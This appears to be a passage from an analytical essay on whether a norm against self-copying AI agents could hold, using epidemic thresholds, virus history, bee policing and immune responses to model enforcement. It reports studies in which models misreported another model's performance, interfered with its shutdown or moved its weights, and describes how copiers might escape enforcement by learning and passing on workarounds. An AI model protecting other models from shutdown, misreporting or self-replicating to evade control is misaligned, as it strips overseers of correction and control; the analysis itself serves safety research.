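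In the abstract of their paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose gating replication, treating variants of models as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control are no longer advantageous. Rana and Singh would turn this into conditions for releasing a system. An agent could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would keep lineage records of prompts, memories and merged models. Such rules would lower u and p. By the calculation, a large enough reduction would suffice, even though control would not be absolute.

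Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people breed AI systems much as they breed domestic animals, by deciding which versions to keep and develop, and that they select mostly for obedience and helpfulness. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, as an example of a drift towards open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that its agents qualify to leave descendants by scoring well on programming tests that people chose.

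Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with breeding on two grounds. First, farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and fur, which don't affect whether a farmer can control the animal, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might well affect whether people can control them. Second, nobody is in charge of the breeding once a model's weights are public, because users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify it. Boudry replies to the first objection that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. He replies to the second that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs in different directions, and the same variety should make it less likely that AI systems all converge on one selfish type.

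This last reply is a good answer to the prediction that AI systems in general will turn selfish, but it does little for a norm against copying. If a thousand breeders work independently, the norm fails if even one of them produces a self-copying agent whose descendants persist. Centralised control reduces the number of chances for this to happen, but a mistake at the centre affects everything the centre controls.

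Boudry also argues that a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But an agent can replicate from the start without such a drive if somebody instructs it to copy itself and its copies receive the same instruction.

Boudry does not really dispute that, and finds it plausible that some AI systems are "bound" to go feral, meaning they will reproduce and compete without human supervision, whether through accident or malice. Boudry also supports an outright ban on releasing self-replicating agents. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues recognise that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely. So the two sides largely agree that a copier will appear, but disagree about how soon.

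Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle in their published reply to Boudry. As worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle is that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Since some experts think AI could cause the collapse of human society, Müller and colleagues conclude that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

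Boudry objects that the precautionary principle covers the harms of a technology but not the harms of going without it. Boudry's main example is opposition to nuclear power, which avoided trivial doses of radiation but led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Boudry accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a separate, narrower rule.

Both sides already want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and few people would miss such agents, so the principle settles less here than either side suggests. It matters when deciding whether to require absolute central control over copying, which would be expensive because companies start and stop copies of models all day as traffic changes. Whether that control is worth the expense depends on what happens if a self-replicating agent escapes anyway.

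Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that feral AI systems would be very hard to stamp out and that attempts to do so would select for hardier ones. But Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI systems help to hunt the feral ones. Müller and colleagues expect the self-copying systems to escape control.

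Müller and colleagues therefore need premises 2 and 5 of the original argument (copies inherit the tendency to copy, and a copier will appear sooner or later), along with the weaker form of premise 4, that some line will eventually last. They also need copies to vary and defenders to fall behind. They don't need premise 1, because a steady supply of new refusers doesn't by itself stop copiers from improving. Boudry's comparison with breeding bears on premise 5, but at most it shows that a copier will take longer to appear. The optimism depends on denying premise 3, which requires somebody to hold copiers back and keep doing so as they change.

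### A single power to control evolution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for central control long before AI agents were a concern. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. Under certain conditions, Bostrom argues, the only possible remedy is a globally coordinated policy to modify the fitness function of future intelligent life, meaning which kinds leave the most successors. Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making power at the top, such as a world government, a singleton.

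A norm against copying is meant to keep u low. Bostrom's remedy would instead limit growth. A power that could make copying hard enough everywhere would push R below 1. It could then tolerate many conversions, because none would lead to a lasting line.

In exchange, the power has to be nearly complete and nearly permanent. A line of copiers could grow in any country the power did not reach. If the power had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting a century would be 37 per cent, the same as the norm's. But a collapse would not necessarily lead to an established line, because a copier would still have to appear and take hold before anybody restored control. If restoring control took a year, and an uncontrolled year carried a 10 per cent chance of an established line, the overall risk would be about 0.1 per cent a year, and the chance of a century without one would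 be about 90 per cent.

For Bostrom's argument to apply to copiers, premises 2 and 3 must hold wherever the single power does not act, so that copiers win by default. It must also be true that only a global power could keep R below 1, which the original argument does not assume. That assumption is doubtful for software, because a copy has to run on a machine, and nearly every machine has an owner who can refuse to run it even if there is no global power.

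## Refusing to host, reporting and removing copies

An agent that never copies itself may still rent a server for another agent's copy, lend it a password, or ignore an unfamiliar process on a machine it manages. The argument's third premise, that refusers do not affect copiers' growth, is true of agents like this but not of agents that also refuse to help others copy themselves.

The norm can therefore be narrow or wide. Under the narrow norm, an agent does not copy itself. Under the wide norm, it also doesn't host, pay, supply or conceal copiers, and it reports or removes any it finds. The narrow norm doesn't change the copying rate b or the removal rate d, unless refusers happen to fill nearly every host. The wide norm lowers b, because copiers have fewer places to go, and raises d, so their copies don't last as long.

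### How many hosts have to be closed

Call a host closed if whoever controls it, whether a person or an agent, will not let a copier run there. Let c be the fraction of hosts that are closed. If a copier picks hosts at random and wastes its attempt whenever it picks a closed one, then

R = R0 × (1 − c),

which is below 1 when

c > 1 − 1/R0.

Faster removal lowers R in proportion, since a copier that lasts half as long makes half as many copies. The table gives the share of hosts that must be closed at the ordinary removal rate and at two and four times that rate.

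| R0 | Ordinary removal | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | none | none |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | none |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 90% | 80% |

The same formula gave the share of hosts that refusers must occupy to keep copiers out, but closing a host is much easier than occupying it. A refuser occupies one host and protects it only until it leaves. An agent that administers ten thousand servers can close all of them, and they stay closed even when empty.

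Closing enough hosts makes conversions far less dangerous. Suppose R0 is 10 and 92 per cent of hosts are closed, so that R is 0.8 and the average line ends after five copiers. If 1,000 of a million agents turned into copiers every year, there would be about 5,000 copiers a year, and none would start a lasting line. That conversion rate is 500,000 times the limit that applied when nobody resisted.

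This calculation's weak point is its assumption that a closed host takes up as much of a copier's time as an open one. Suppose that checking whether a host is open takes one minute and that copying onto it takes 50, roughly the pace of the chain of copies in the Palisade experiment. If every host is open, a copier makes a copy every 51 minutes. If nine in ten are closed, it needs ten checks on average to find an open one, and a copy takes 60 minutes. Closing 90 per cent of the hosts therefore cuts the copying rate by only 15 per cent, though the copiers will run out of hosts sooner.

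Reporting fixes this. Let w be the chance that a failed attempt on a closed host leads somebody to find and remove the copier that made it. On each attempt, the copier succeeds with probability 1 − c and loses its own place with probability c × w. If nothing else removes it, it makes

R = (1 − c)/(c × w)

copies on average, and R is below 1 when w is greater than (1 − c)/c. With 90 per cent of hosts closed, about 11 per cent of failed attempts have to end in removal. With 99 per cent closed, about 1 per cent is enough, but with only half closed, every failed attempt would have to. A copier gains nothing here by working slowly, because each attempt carries the same odds however long it waits between them.

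An agent that refuses to host a self-copying agent but tells no one may contribute very little. Its refusal matters most when it also reports the attempt and somebody acts on the report.

### What IBM learned from computer viruses

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, researchers at IBM, began applying the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses in 1991. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) reviewed the results in *Computer Viruses*. Like the equation for copiers, the models have a birth rate (new infections) and a death rate (infections found and cleaned up), so they have the same threshold. In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, infections rose and then levelled off. With a birth rate 10 per cent below the death rate, the virus reached a few machines and vanished.

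The IBM group could compare this with six years of records from several hundred thousand office PCs. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than 10 per cent had ever caused an incident on those PCs. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. Even the successful ones affected a small fraction of machines, and well-prepared organisations had about one incident per thousand PCs each quarter.

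That small fraction needed explaining, because a simple epidemic model predicts that a virus above the threshold will usually become very common. One reason was that people shared disks mainly within small groups, which slowed the spread. Another was the "kill signal", Kephart and White's term for warning and checking an infected machine's neighbours once somebody finds the infection.

A short calculation shows why such warnings are effective. Suppose people find each copier at rate d and, whenever they find one, immediately check every machine it copied itself to. A copy now ends as soon as somebody finds either it or its parent. Since people find the parent at a rate of at least d too, the copy lasts at most half as long on average, and R falls by at least half. Perfect warnings between neighbours would therefore stop any copier with R0 below 2, even if no hosts closed and people got no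 better at finding copiers in the first place. If only half of the warnings worked, R would fall by about a quarter.

The warnings work only if the copier has not erased the records of where it went. They also follow the infection, so a machine receives one only after a neighbour is infected. Chen (2001) criticised the kill-signal model on these grounds and proposed spreading countermeasures through a separate network that also reaches uninfected machines. IBM had already built something similar. *Fighting Computer Viruses*, by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, describes a prototype in which a PC sent any suspicious program to a central machine, which usually took less than five minutes to work out how to recognise and remove the virus. The central machine then sent the cure to that PC and to others on the same network.

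The IBM records are also evidence that a few careful organisations can't protect everybody. Anti-virus software and central handling of incidents made outbreaks much smaller inside the firms that used them, but White and colleagues, who made such software themselves, concluded that the software had done little to change which viruses were common in the world. Even old anti-virus programs could detect all the common viruses, which survived on the machines of people who had no anti-virus software.

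An accident of software design did curb one common kind of virus. Viruses that infect program files caused about half of all incidents until Microsoft's Windows 3.1 became popular in the early 1990s. Windows usually failed to start on a machine with such a virus, so owners had to remove it to get back to work, whether or not they knew what was wrong. By mid-1995, another kind of virus, which did not interfere with Windows, caused nearly 90 per cent of incidents. An operating system or cloud platform that stopped working whenever an unauthorised model ran on it might curb self-copying AI agents in the same way, without relying on anyone's vigilance.

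A single burst of vigilance had much less effect. In early 1992, news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on possibly millions of computers on 6 March. Huge numbers of people checked their machines in the two weeks before that date and found few cases of Michelangelo but many of other viruses. Incident reports dropped for a few months and then rose again, because the search had removed many infections but not permanently changed the birth or death rate of any virus.

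### Machines with many links

The threshold c > 1 − 1/R0 assumes that all hosts are equally useful to a copier. In real networks, a few machines have far more links than the rest. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) showed that this can make the threshold disappear.

Let λ be the average number of copies that a machine sends down one of its links before somebody cleans it. In their model,

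R = λ × (average of k²)/(average of k),

where k is a machine's number of links. The square appears because a machine with many links is both easier to reach and better placed to pass copies on.

In a network where 1 per cent of machines have 1,000 links and the rest have 10, the average is 19.9 links and the average of the squares is 10,099. With λ at 0.02, R is about 10. If every machine had 19.9 links, R would be 0.4, and a copier would die out without any enforcement. Stopping it in the uneven network by closing machines at random would mean closing 90 per cent of them. But closing only the 1 per cent with 1,000 links would bring R down to about 0.1, because roughly half of every other machine's links lead to them.

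In a scale-free network, machines with very many links are common enough that the average of k² grows without limit as the network grows. If the network is large enough, R is above 1 for any λ, however small. Closing machines at random does not bring R below 1 unless it closes practically all of them. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested this by simulation in *Immunization of complex networks*. In a network whose machines had similar numbers of links, protecting about 38 per cent at random ended the infection. In a scale-free network with the same λ, random protection ended it only if it covered the whole network, whereas protecting the best-connected 16 per cent was enough. On a real map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, protecting a quarter of them at random cut the infected share by less than half.

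An infection that persists may still be rare, which makes this less of a problem for enforcement than it sounds. In a scale-free network with an average of six links, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula puts a virus with λ = 0.05 on about one machine in 400. They thought this explained why real viruses lasted so long at such low levels. They found that families of viruses typically survived for six to 14 months, although a remedy was usually on sale within weeks. Real networks are also finite, so the threshold is low rather than absent. It is higher where a machine's neighbours tend to be linked to each other, as they are on the Internet. Eguíluz and Klemm argue in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* that this feature protects the Internet against the spread of viruses.

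It isn't obvious what counts as a link for an AI copier. Almost any machine on the Internet can send a message to almost any other, but a message is rarely enough to get a program onto the other machine. Programs get in through stored passwords, administrators' accounts and software updates, which are very unevenly distributed. One administrator's account at a hosting company may give access to thousands of machines, while a television box may give access to none. A thousand agents that guard such administrators' accounts could therefore do more to keep R low than a million that guard only the machines they run on.

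### How honeybees stop workers from breeding

Honeybee colonies show that a large population can refrain from breeding for a very long time when its members enforce the restraint on one another. Worker bees cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Experiments in Ratnieks and Visscher's *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989) showed that workers pick out and destroy eggs laid by other workers. According to the paper, about one in a thousand of a colony's males is a worker's son, though many could be if workers left these eggs alone.

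Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers lay eggs in ordinary colonies and how quickly those eggs disappear. Visscher used an enzyme that differs between bees to work out who had laid each of 1,950 eggs. After correcting for eggs that had disappeared before collection, Visscher estimated that workers laid about 7 per cent of the male eggs, though the data fit anything from 4 to 14 per cent. Visscher also put worker-laid eggs into colonies and counted them every 15 minutes. They disappeared at a rate of about 2.6 per cent a minute, so half were gone within 27 minutes and only about 4 per cent were left after two hours. The rate must fall later, because some worker-laid eggs survive the three days it takes to hatch, though fewer than one in a hundred develops.

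Most workers refrain from laying eggs, but a few, perhaps one in ten thousand, keep laying. The others keep removing the eggs, and Visscher calls this a stalemate.

Policing might also explain why so few workers try to lay eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this in honeybees and nine species of wasp. They measured the effectiveness of policing in each species by estimating how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. They then compared that with the share of workers that had active ovaries.

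| | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. The correlation was very strong (−0.94) and remained significant after accounting for some species being close relatives. Kinship could not explain the pattern, because more workers laid eggs in species where workers were more closely related to each other.

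Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove that policing causes the restraint. The last column looks like better evidence, because it compares colonies of the same species. Policing stops when a colony loses its queen, and more than a third of honeybee workers then develop active ovaries. But the colony also loses the queen's chemical signals. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* (Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues, 2018) found that, among the Cape honeybee workers that take over other bees' colonies, all of those from queenless colonies had active ovaries, compared with 11 per cent of those from colonies with a queen. The paper attributes the difference to these signals. Some of the honeybees' restraint may therefore be a response to the signals and not to the threat of losing their eggs.

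In theory, at least, kinship alone would not be enough to stop workers from laying eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), calculate what share of workers would be expected to lay if nobody interfered. In a large colony, that share is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the workers' relatedness to each other. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which makes r about 0.3, so the formula predicts that 54 per cent of workers would lay. That is roughly the share in queenless colonies, and hundreds of times the share in colonies with a queen.

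Relatedness explains why worker bees police each other by eating each other's eggs. A worker is related to her brothers, the queen's sons, by 0.25. She is related to another worker's son by 0.375 if the two workers have the same father and by 0.125 if they don't. When the queen has mated with ten males, nine in ten of a worker's sisters have a different father from hers, and her average relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.15. A worker who eats another worker's egg makes room for one of the queen's, and so helps a closer relative. As this reasoning predicts, *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006) reports that colonies rear workers' sons about a hundred times less often in species whose queens mate with several males.

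Hornet workers police each other even though their queens usually mate once, so relatedness doesn't fully explain policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that researchers have given too little attention to a simpler benefit of policing, which is that a colony works more efficiently when fewer of its workers breed.

Worker policing in insect colonies is a counterexample to Hardin's claim that restraint must eliminate itself. The workers that police leave almost no offspring, but policing continues because the queen passes on the genes for it. A developer that trains every new agent to remove agents that copy themselves plays the same part as the queen.

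Among bees, destroying workers' eggs has two effects, and the second does not carry over to software. It immediately reduces the number of workers' sons, and over many generations it makes laying a poor strategy, so fewer workers are born inclined to try. The second effect depends on workers being able to pass on their genes by helping the queen instead. An agent that stops copying itself has no such alternative. Enforcement can remove self-copying agents, but it can't make restraint a better strategy for them, and it may favour those best at evading it, as the next section discusses.

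### Why anyone would enforce

An agent that checks for copiers uses computing time it could have spent on its owner's work, and a company that investigates reports has to pay people to do it. A copier removed from one firm's server would mostly have spread elsewhere, so nearly all of the benefit goes to others. Each firm would therefore prefer that the others did the checking.

Hardin thought this kind of problem had an ordinary political solution, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Society prevents bank robbery by making arrangements that keep banks from becoming a commons, not by appealing to robbers' sense of responsibility. People grumble about compulsory taxes but accept them because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. The equivalent for AI agents would be a law requiring every hosting company to check what runs on its machines. At least where the law applied,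 no company would then lose business to a less careful rival.

Hardin's answer assumes that somebody will enforce the agreement. *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, a 1986 paper by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, examined what happens without a state. In its simulation, each of 20 players could cheat to gain 3 points, while every other player lost 1. Any player who saw the cheating could punish it, in which case the cheater lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Players who scored well left more copies of their strategy in the next round. Punishment kept cheating down at first, but players who left the punishing to others avoided losing the 2 points and gradually took over. Cheating returned once few players punished it.

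These players, known as second-order free riders, obey the norm but do nothing to enforce it. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who sees cheating and lets it pass. The norm held in all five runs with this rule. But in 2005 José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model and found that they could reverse that result by running the simulation for longer or changing the payoffs slightly.

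Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave a more general treatment in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). They found two ways punishment can last. In the first, one individual gains so much from everyone's cooperation that coercing all the others is worthwhile even without help. A large cloud company might be in this position. If copiers stole ten million dollars' worth of its computing time each year and a detection team cost one million, it would hire the team whatever its rivals did.

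The second way resembles Axelrod's metanorm. If punishment is severe enough, a strategy of cooperating, punishing those who don't, and punishing those who fail to punish is evolutionarily stable. But the same mechanism can stabilise any behaviour, including one that benefits nobody. If most agents punished those that refused to host copies, hosting copies would be just as stable. Punishment can preserve a norm that is already common, but it is no reason to expect a norm against copying rather than its opposite.

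Both models also assume that successful strategies spread, but refusers' strategies don't spread this way because refusers have no offspring. If checking for copiers takes up 2 per cent of an agent's time, refusers that skip it will get slightly more done, but they won't multiply as a result. Developers determine what share of refusers enforce the norm. Having no offspring makes the norm easier to keep in this one respect, because training could produce a population in which every agent reports copiers, and no free riders would emerge within it to replace them.

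Developers then face the free-rider problem. A developer whose agents spend 2 per cent of their time on checks has to charge a little more than one whose agents do none, and customers gain almost nothing from paying the difference. This is a much smaller problem than Axelrod's, since there are perhaps a few dozen developers to watch instead of millions of agents, and governments can regulate most of them. Checking also adds little expense if agents check only the machines they already manage.

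A lot of the enforcement needs no punishment in the strict sense. Ratnieks and Wenseleers distinguish punishment, which deters an individual from acting selfishly in future, from policing, which need not. Deleting a copier counts as policing because it lowers R even if no copier learns from it. Deterrence matters for the people and companies that might shelter copiers, since they can weigh a fine against a profit.

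### Whether AI agents would report each other

Experiments so far have produced mixed evidence on whether obedient AI systems would reliably hunt down feral ones, as Boudry expects.

Air and colleagues found that current models do not reliably refuse requests to help with copying. An agent that carries out such a request has broken the wide norm even if it has never copied itself.

A more worrying result is that agents sometimes protect other models without being asked. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues gave leading models ordinary tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. Several of them sometimes misreported the other model's performance, interfered with the shutdown procedure, or moved its weights to another machine. The scenarios were artificial, and the behaviour varied greatly between models and set-ups, so the results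 don't show how often it would happen in normal use. They do show that an agent can help another model reproduce without trying to copy itself, which the narrow norm does nothing to prevent.

Agents can also be quick to report. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes contacted the authorities or the press when it found serious wrongdoing by the people it worked for, mainly when its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. Those reports were about people, and a model may treat another AI system differently. Still, they suggest that an agent's readiness to report depends heavily on its instructions, which developers and operators can change.

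Agents would have to be careful about how readily they reported suspected copiers. Suppose one process in a million is a copier, and an agent that inspects processes recognises every copier but wrongly reports one harmless process in 10,000. It will make about a hundred false reports for each true one, and people who receive that many false alarms tend to stop reading them. The signatures that Rana and Singh propose would reduce the problem if other agents could check them.

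The chance that a failed attempt to copy leads to the copier's removal, w, matters most for the threshold. Researchers could measure it by releasing a harmless copier into an isolated network of agents doing ordinary work, then counting how many of its failed attempts led to a report and how many of those reports led somebody to shut the copier down. If nine tenths of the hosts in that network were closed, w would have to exceed 11 per cent.

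## How enforcement fails, and whether enforcers should copy

The thresholds for closing hosts and removing copies are based on the assumptions that each copier runs the same risk of removal however many others there are, and that enforcers recognise the ten-thousandth copier as easily as the first. Either assumption could be wrong, because copiers may become too numerous for enforcers to keep up with or change in ways that enforcers miss.

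### When removals cannot keep up

Some removals take a person's time. An investigator has to trace the copier, find out who owns the machine and persuade the owner to wipe it. Suppose enforcers can manage at most C removals a day, and that copiers would otherwise grow at rate r per day. If N is the number of copiers, then

dN/dt = rN − C,

as long as there are enough copiers to keep the enforcers busy. The number falls if rN is less than C and rises if rN is greater, so enforcers lose control once N passes C/r.

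For a line that doubles every week, r is 0.693/7, or 0.099 per day. With 1,000 removals a day, the limit is about 10,100 copiers. A line that starts with one copier reaches that limit in about 93 days (ln(10,100)/0.099) if nobody removes any of its members earlier.

Near the limit, a small difference in the initial number of copiers has large consequences. If there are 9,100 at the start, enforcers remove them all in a little over three weeks. If there are 11,100, enforcers face more than a million ten weeks later, even though they have removed 70,000 by then.

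Hiring more investigators gives enforcers little extra time. Doubling the removals to 2,000 a day doubles the limit, but an undisturbed line reaches the new limit after 100 days, only a week later than it would have reached the old one. Halving the growth rate also doubles the limit, and the line then takes 200 days to reach it. But if a million agents that share a model all start copying at once, they are already at about a hundred times the original limit, without months of growth, and enforcers would have to remove 99,000 a day just to stop them from increasing.

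Health authorities had this problem with COVID-19. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) modelled a country the size of Germany with a fixed limit on contact tracing. In one simulation, 4,000 infections arrived from abroad, most of them within a week. Tracing contained the outbreak if it could handle 718 known new cases a day, but failed if it could handle only 470. The larger system could also absorb a single wave of 3,331 infections. When waves of that size came every six weeks, the second overwhelmed it, and when they came every three months, the third did.

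A ceiling also makes failure abrupt. Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, simulated ten million people with 1,000 tests a day. Testing and tracing stopped outbreaks with R0 below about 2.5, but just above that value about half the population caught the disease. Once cases exceeded the daily tests, the disease spread faster than exponentially, because delays in testing gave infected people more time to pass it on. Scarselli and colleagues found a similar acceleration in Italy's second wave. The size of the effect depends on the model, though. In *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities*, it was only moderate, but far from negligible.

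The ceiling applies to work that people do case by case, but hardly to a security update that a million machines install automatically. This is one reason to prefer securing machines that could host copies over pursuing agents that copy themselves.

Limited capacity also makes it more important to prevent copiers from appearing. *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* explains why in the case of travel restrictions. If tracing capacity is unlimited, restrictions don't affect whether an epidemic eventually happens, because either tracing stops every outbreak or the restrictions only delay one. If capacity is limited, fewer arrivals make overload less likely. A low conversion rate would likewise make enforcers less likely to be overloaded.

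### Enforcers that copy themselves

An obvious remedy is to let enforcers copy themselves too, but only when copiers appear. Such an enforcer would resemble the retaliator in Maynard Smith and Price's model of animal contests, which escalates only when its opponent does. It would behave exactly like a refuser until a copier appeared, but it would follow a weaker norm than a ban on all copying.

A known weakness of the retaliator is that, while nobody escalates, an animal that would never fight back does just as well, so neither ESS condition prevents such animals from becoming common by chance. Among AI agents, though, somebody would probably cut the readiness to multiply after ten years without needing it, because it costs money to maintain and test.

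The vertebrate immune system works much like this. A body can't keep many cells ready for every possible infection, so it keeps a few of each kind and multiplies the ones it needs. In a mouse, a few hundred T cells that recognise a particular virus can become several million in about a week. Roughly nine in ten of those die over the following weeks, and the rest remain as a reserve.

Suppose the enforcers multiply, so that their number and their daily removals both grow at rate g per day. If g is less than r, the limit rises from C/r to C/(r − g), where C is the number of removals on the first day. If g is at least r, there is no limit, and enforcers eventually win however many copiers there are at the start. The table applies this to 100,000 copiers that double weekly, which is ten times the limit for a fixed group of 1,000 enforcers who each remove one copier a day. It assumes that neither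 side runs out of machines.

| Enforcers | Time to clear the copiers | Enforcers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, fixed | never | 1,000 |
| 1,000, doubling weekly | 100 days | 20 million |
| 1,000, doubling daily | 7 days | 120,000 |
| 20,000, all started on the first day | 7 days | 20,000 |

If enforcers only match the copiers' growth rate, the copiers eventually decline, but not before reaching about 74 million. Enforcers therefore have to multiply much faster. They probably could, since they would run on machines whose owners had agreed to host them, while copiers have to break in or pay.

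A growing response is also harder for new variants to escape. *Within-Host Stochastic Emergence Dynamics of Immune-Escape Mutants* models a pathogen that is losing to an immune response but may mutate before it disappears. A mutant that appears late faces a larger response, which keeps growing while the mutant is still rare.

The drawback is that every enforcer can now copy itself and has permission to do so. The immune system has a similar risk. Lymphoma is a cancer of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that multiply in response to infection, and many lymphomas begin in B cells when these are dividing quickly and their antibody genes are mutating at a high rate. In the third row of the table, enforcers make about 119,000 copies of themselves. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the rule that makes it stop copying, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least one will lose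 it. After six such responses, the chance is about half.

Selection could also weaken the rule. Enforcers that start copying on weaker evidence, or stop a little later, leave more copies. If operators keep the survivors for the next alarm, the enforcers that copy most readily become more common with each alarm. Deleting all of them afterwards and restarting from the original file would prevent this. A limit on the number of generations would also prevent it, and seven would be enough in the example. Many human cells have such a limit because the caps on their chromosomes shorten with each division, but most cancers switch on an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. A generation counter for AI enforcers should therefore be stored where they can't edit it.

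Enforcers would also be hard to distinguish from violators, because an enforcer copies itself when it responds to a violation. Other enforcers that mistook it for a violator would copy themselves in response, and would then look like violators too. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers a related case in which replicating AI lineages become partners of humans. The lineages' interests might diverge from their partners', and keeping them aligned would then require policing, sanctions or partner choice. Enforcers that copy themselves would probably need similar policing, since their interests could diverge too.

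### Building enforcers instead

In the last row of the table, a supplier starts 20,000 enforcers at once from a stored file. They clear the copiers in the same week, with a sixth as many enforcers at the end, and none of them copies itself. A body benefits from exponential growth because it cannot store millions of every kind of cell, but a software supplier needs only one file for each kind of enforcer and enough machines to run them.

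Bodies also use this method. An adult's bone marrow makes roughly 100 billion neutrophils a day, white blood cells that attack bacteria and cannot divide. Neutrophils do not start cancers, but the dividing cells that produce them can, causing leukaemia. Supplying enforcers this way moves the danger to the suppliers, but a few suppliers are easier to guard than 120,000 enforcers.

Ordinary enforcers are safer than self-copying ones but still carry some risk, because any capable agent that can reach its own files might manage to copy them. Supplying ordinary enforcers also requires someone to have 20,000 machines free at short notice, and the supplier must still be working when the alarm comes. If an attacker disabled the supplier, no more ordinary enforcers could be added, whereas self-copying enforcers could keep multiplying. That advantage seems too small to justify self-copying enforcers,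 since several independent suppliers would give much the same protection.

### Variants that enforcement misses

Enforcement that never runs out of capacity can still fail through escape, when a variant appears that it can't contain. A line with R = 0.8 makes four more copies on average before it dies out, and each may differ from its parent in a way that lets it spread.

Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, modelled this for animal diseases that infect people but do not yet spread well among them. Let µ be the chance that any one new infection, or here any one new copy, is an escape variant. A line makes R/(1 − R) further copies on average, so the number of variants is about

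µR/(1 − R)

per introduction when µ is small. If one copy in 10,000 is an escape variant and R is 0.8, one introduction in 2,500 produces one. Suppose the variant has R = 2 and so, with constant rates, an even chance of surviving its early days. One introduction in 5,000 then starts a lasting line.

| R under enforcement | Further copies per introduction | Introductions per lasting line | Average wait at one introduction a day |
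|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 20,000 | 55 years |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5,000 | 14 years |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2,200 | 6 years |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1,100 | 3 years |

Every line of the original copier dies out in all four rows, but if people keep releasing copiers, one eventually lasts. Antia and colleagues found that the outcome depends most strongly on the introduced strain's R and only modestly on the variant's. Enforcers who have pushed R just below 1 therefore have good reason to push it lower.

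Escape also limits how many conversions the norm can survive. With R at 0.8 and the figures above, a million agents producing 1,000 copiers a year would start a lasting line every five years on average, whereas without escape they would start none. Keeping the risk of a lasting line below 1 per cent over ten years would require fewer than five conversions per million agent-years. That limit is 2,500 times looser than the one without enforcement.

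Serra (2006), in *On the waiting time to escape*, calculated how many generations pass before such a line produces a variant that survives. When variants are rare, the chance of this happening in a given generation is multiplied by R with each generation. At R = 0.8, about half of all escapes happen within three generations, quite possibly before anybody has noticed the line.

*Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention* (Iwasa, Michor and Nowak, 2003) examines what happens when treatment begins after the population has already grown. If there are 10,000 copiers when enforcement starts and brings R down to 0.8, they make about 40,000 further copies before dying out. On average, four of these copies are escape variants, and the chance that at least one variant starts a lasting line is 86 per cent. Greener's *A Deadly Selection* illustrates the theory with a tumour, which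 has a critical size for escape from a drug. The corresponding size here is 5,000 copiers, the number that produces one lasting line on average. A line that doubles weekly passes this size after 86 days, a week before it exceeds the capacity of 1,000 removals a day.

Nobody has measured µ for AI copiers, and it could be very low or very high. It is zero if copies are exact and never change afterwards. Random errors are also a poor source of improvements. Hintze found that every error in a model's program code was fatal. *Evolutionary Invasion and Escape in the Presence of Deleterious Mutations* (Loverdo and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) reports that 20 to 40 per cent of single-letter mutations in various viruses are lethal. In its model, a line below replacement needs some mutation to have any chance of survival, but too much mutation ruins that chance.

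However, an AI copier can read an error message, try another method and leave its copies a note about what worked, rather than relying on random errors. If one copy in ten got around enforcement this way and passed the method on, about one introduction in ten would start a lasting line at R = 0.8. So the biological models probably underestimate the risk from capable copiers.

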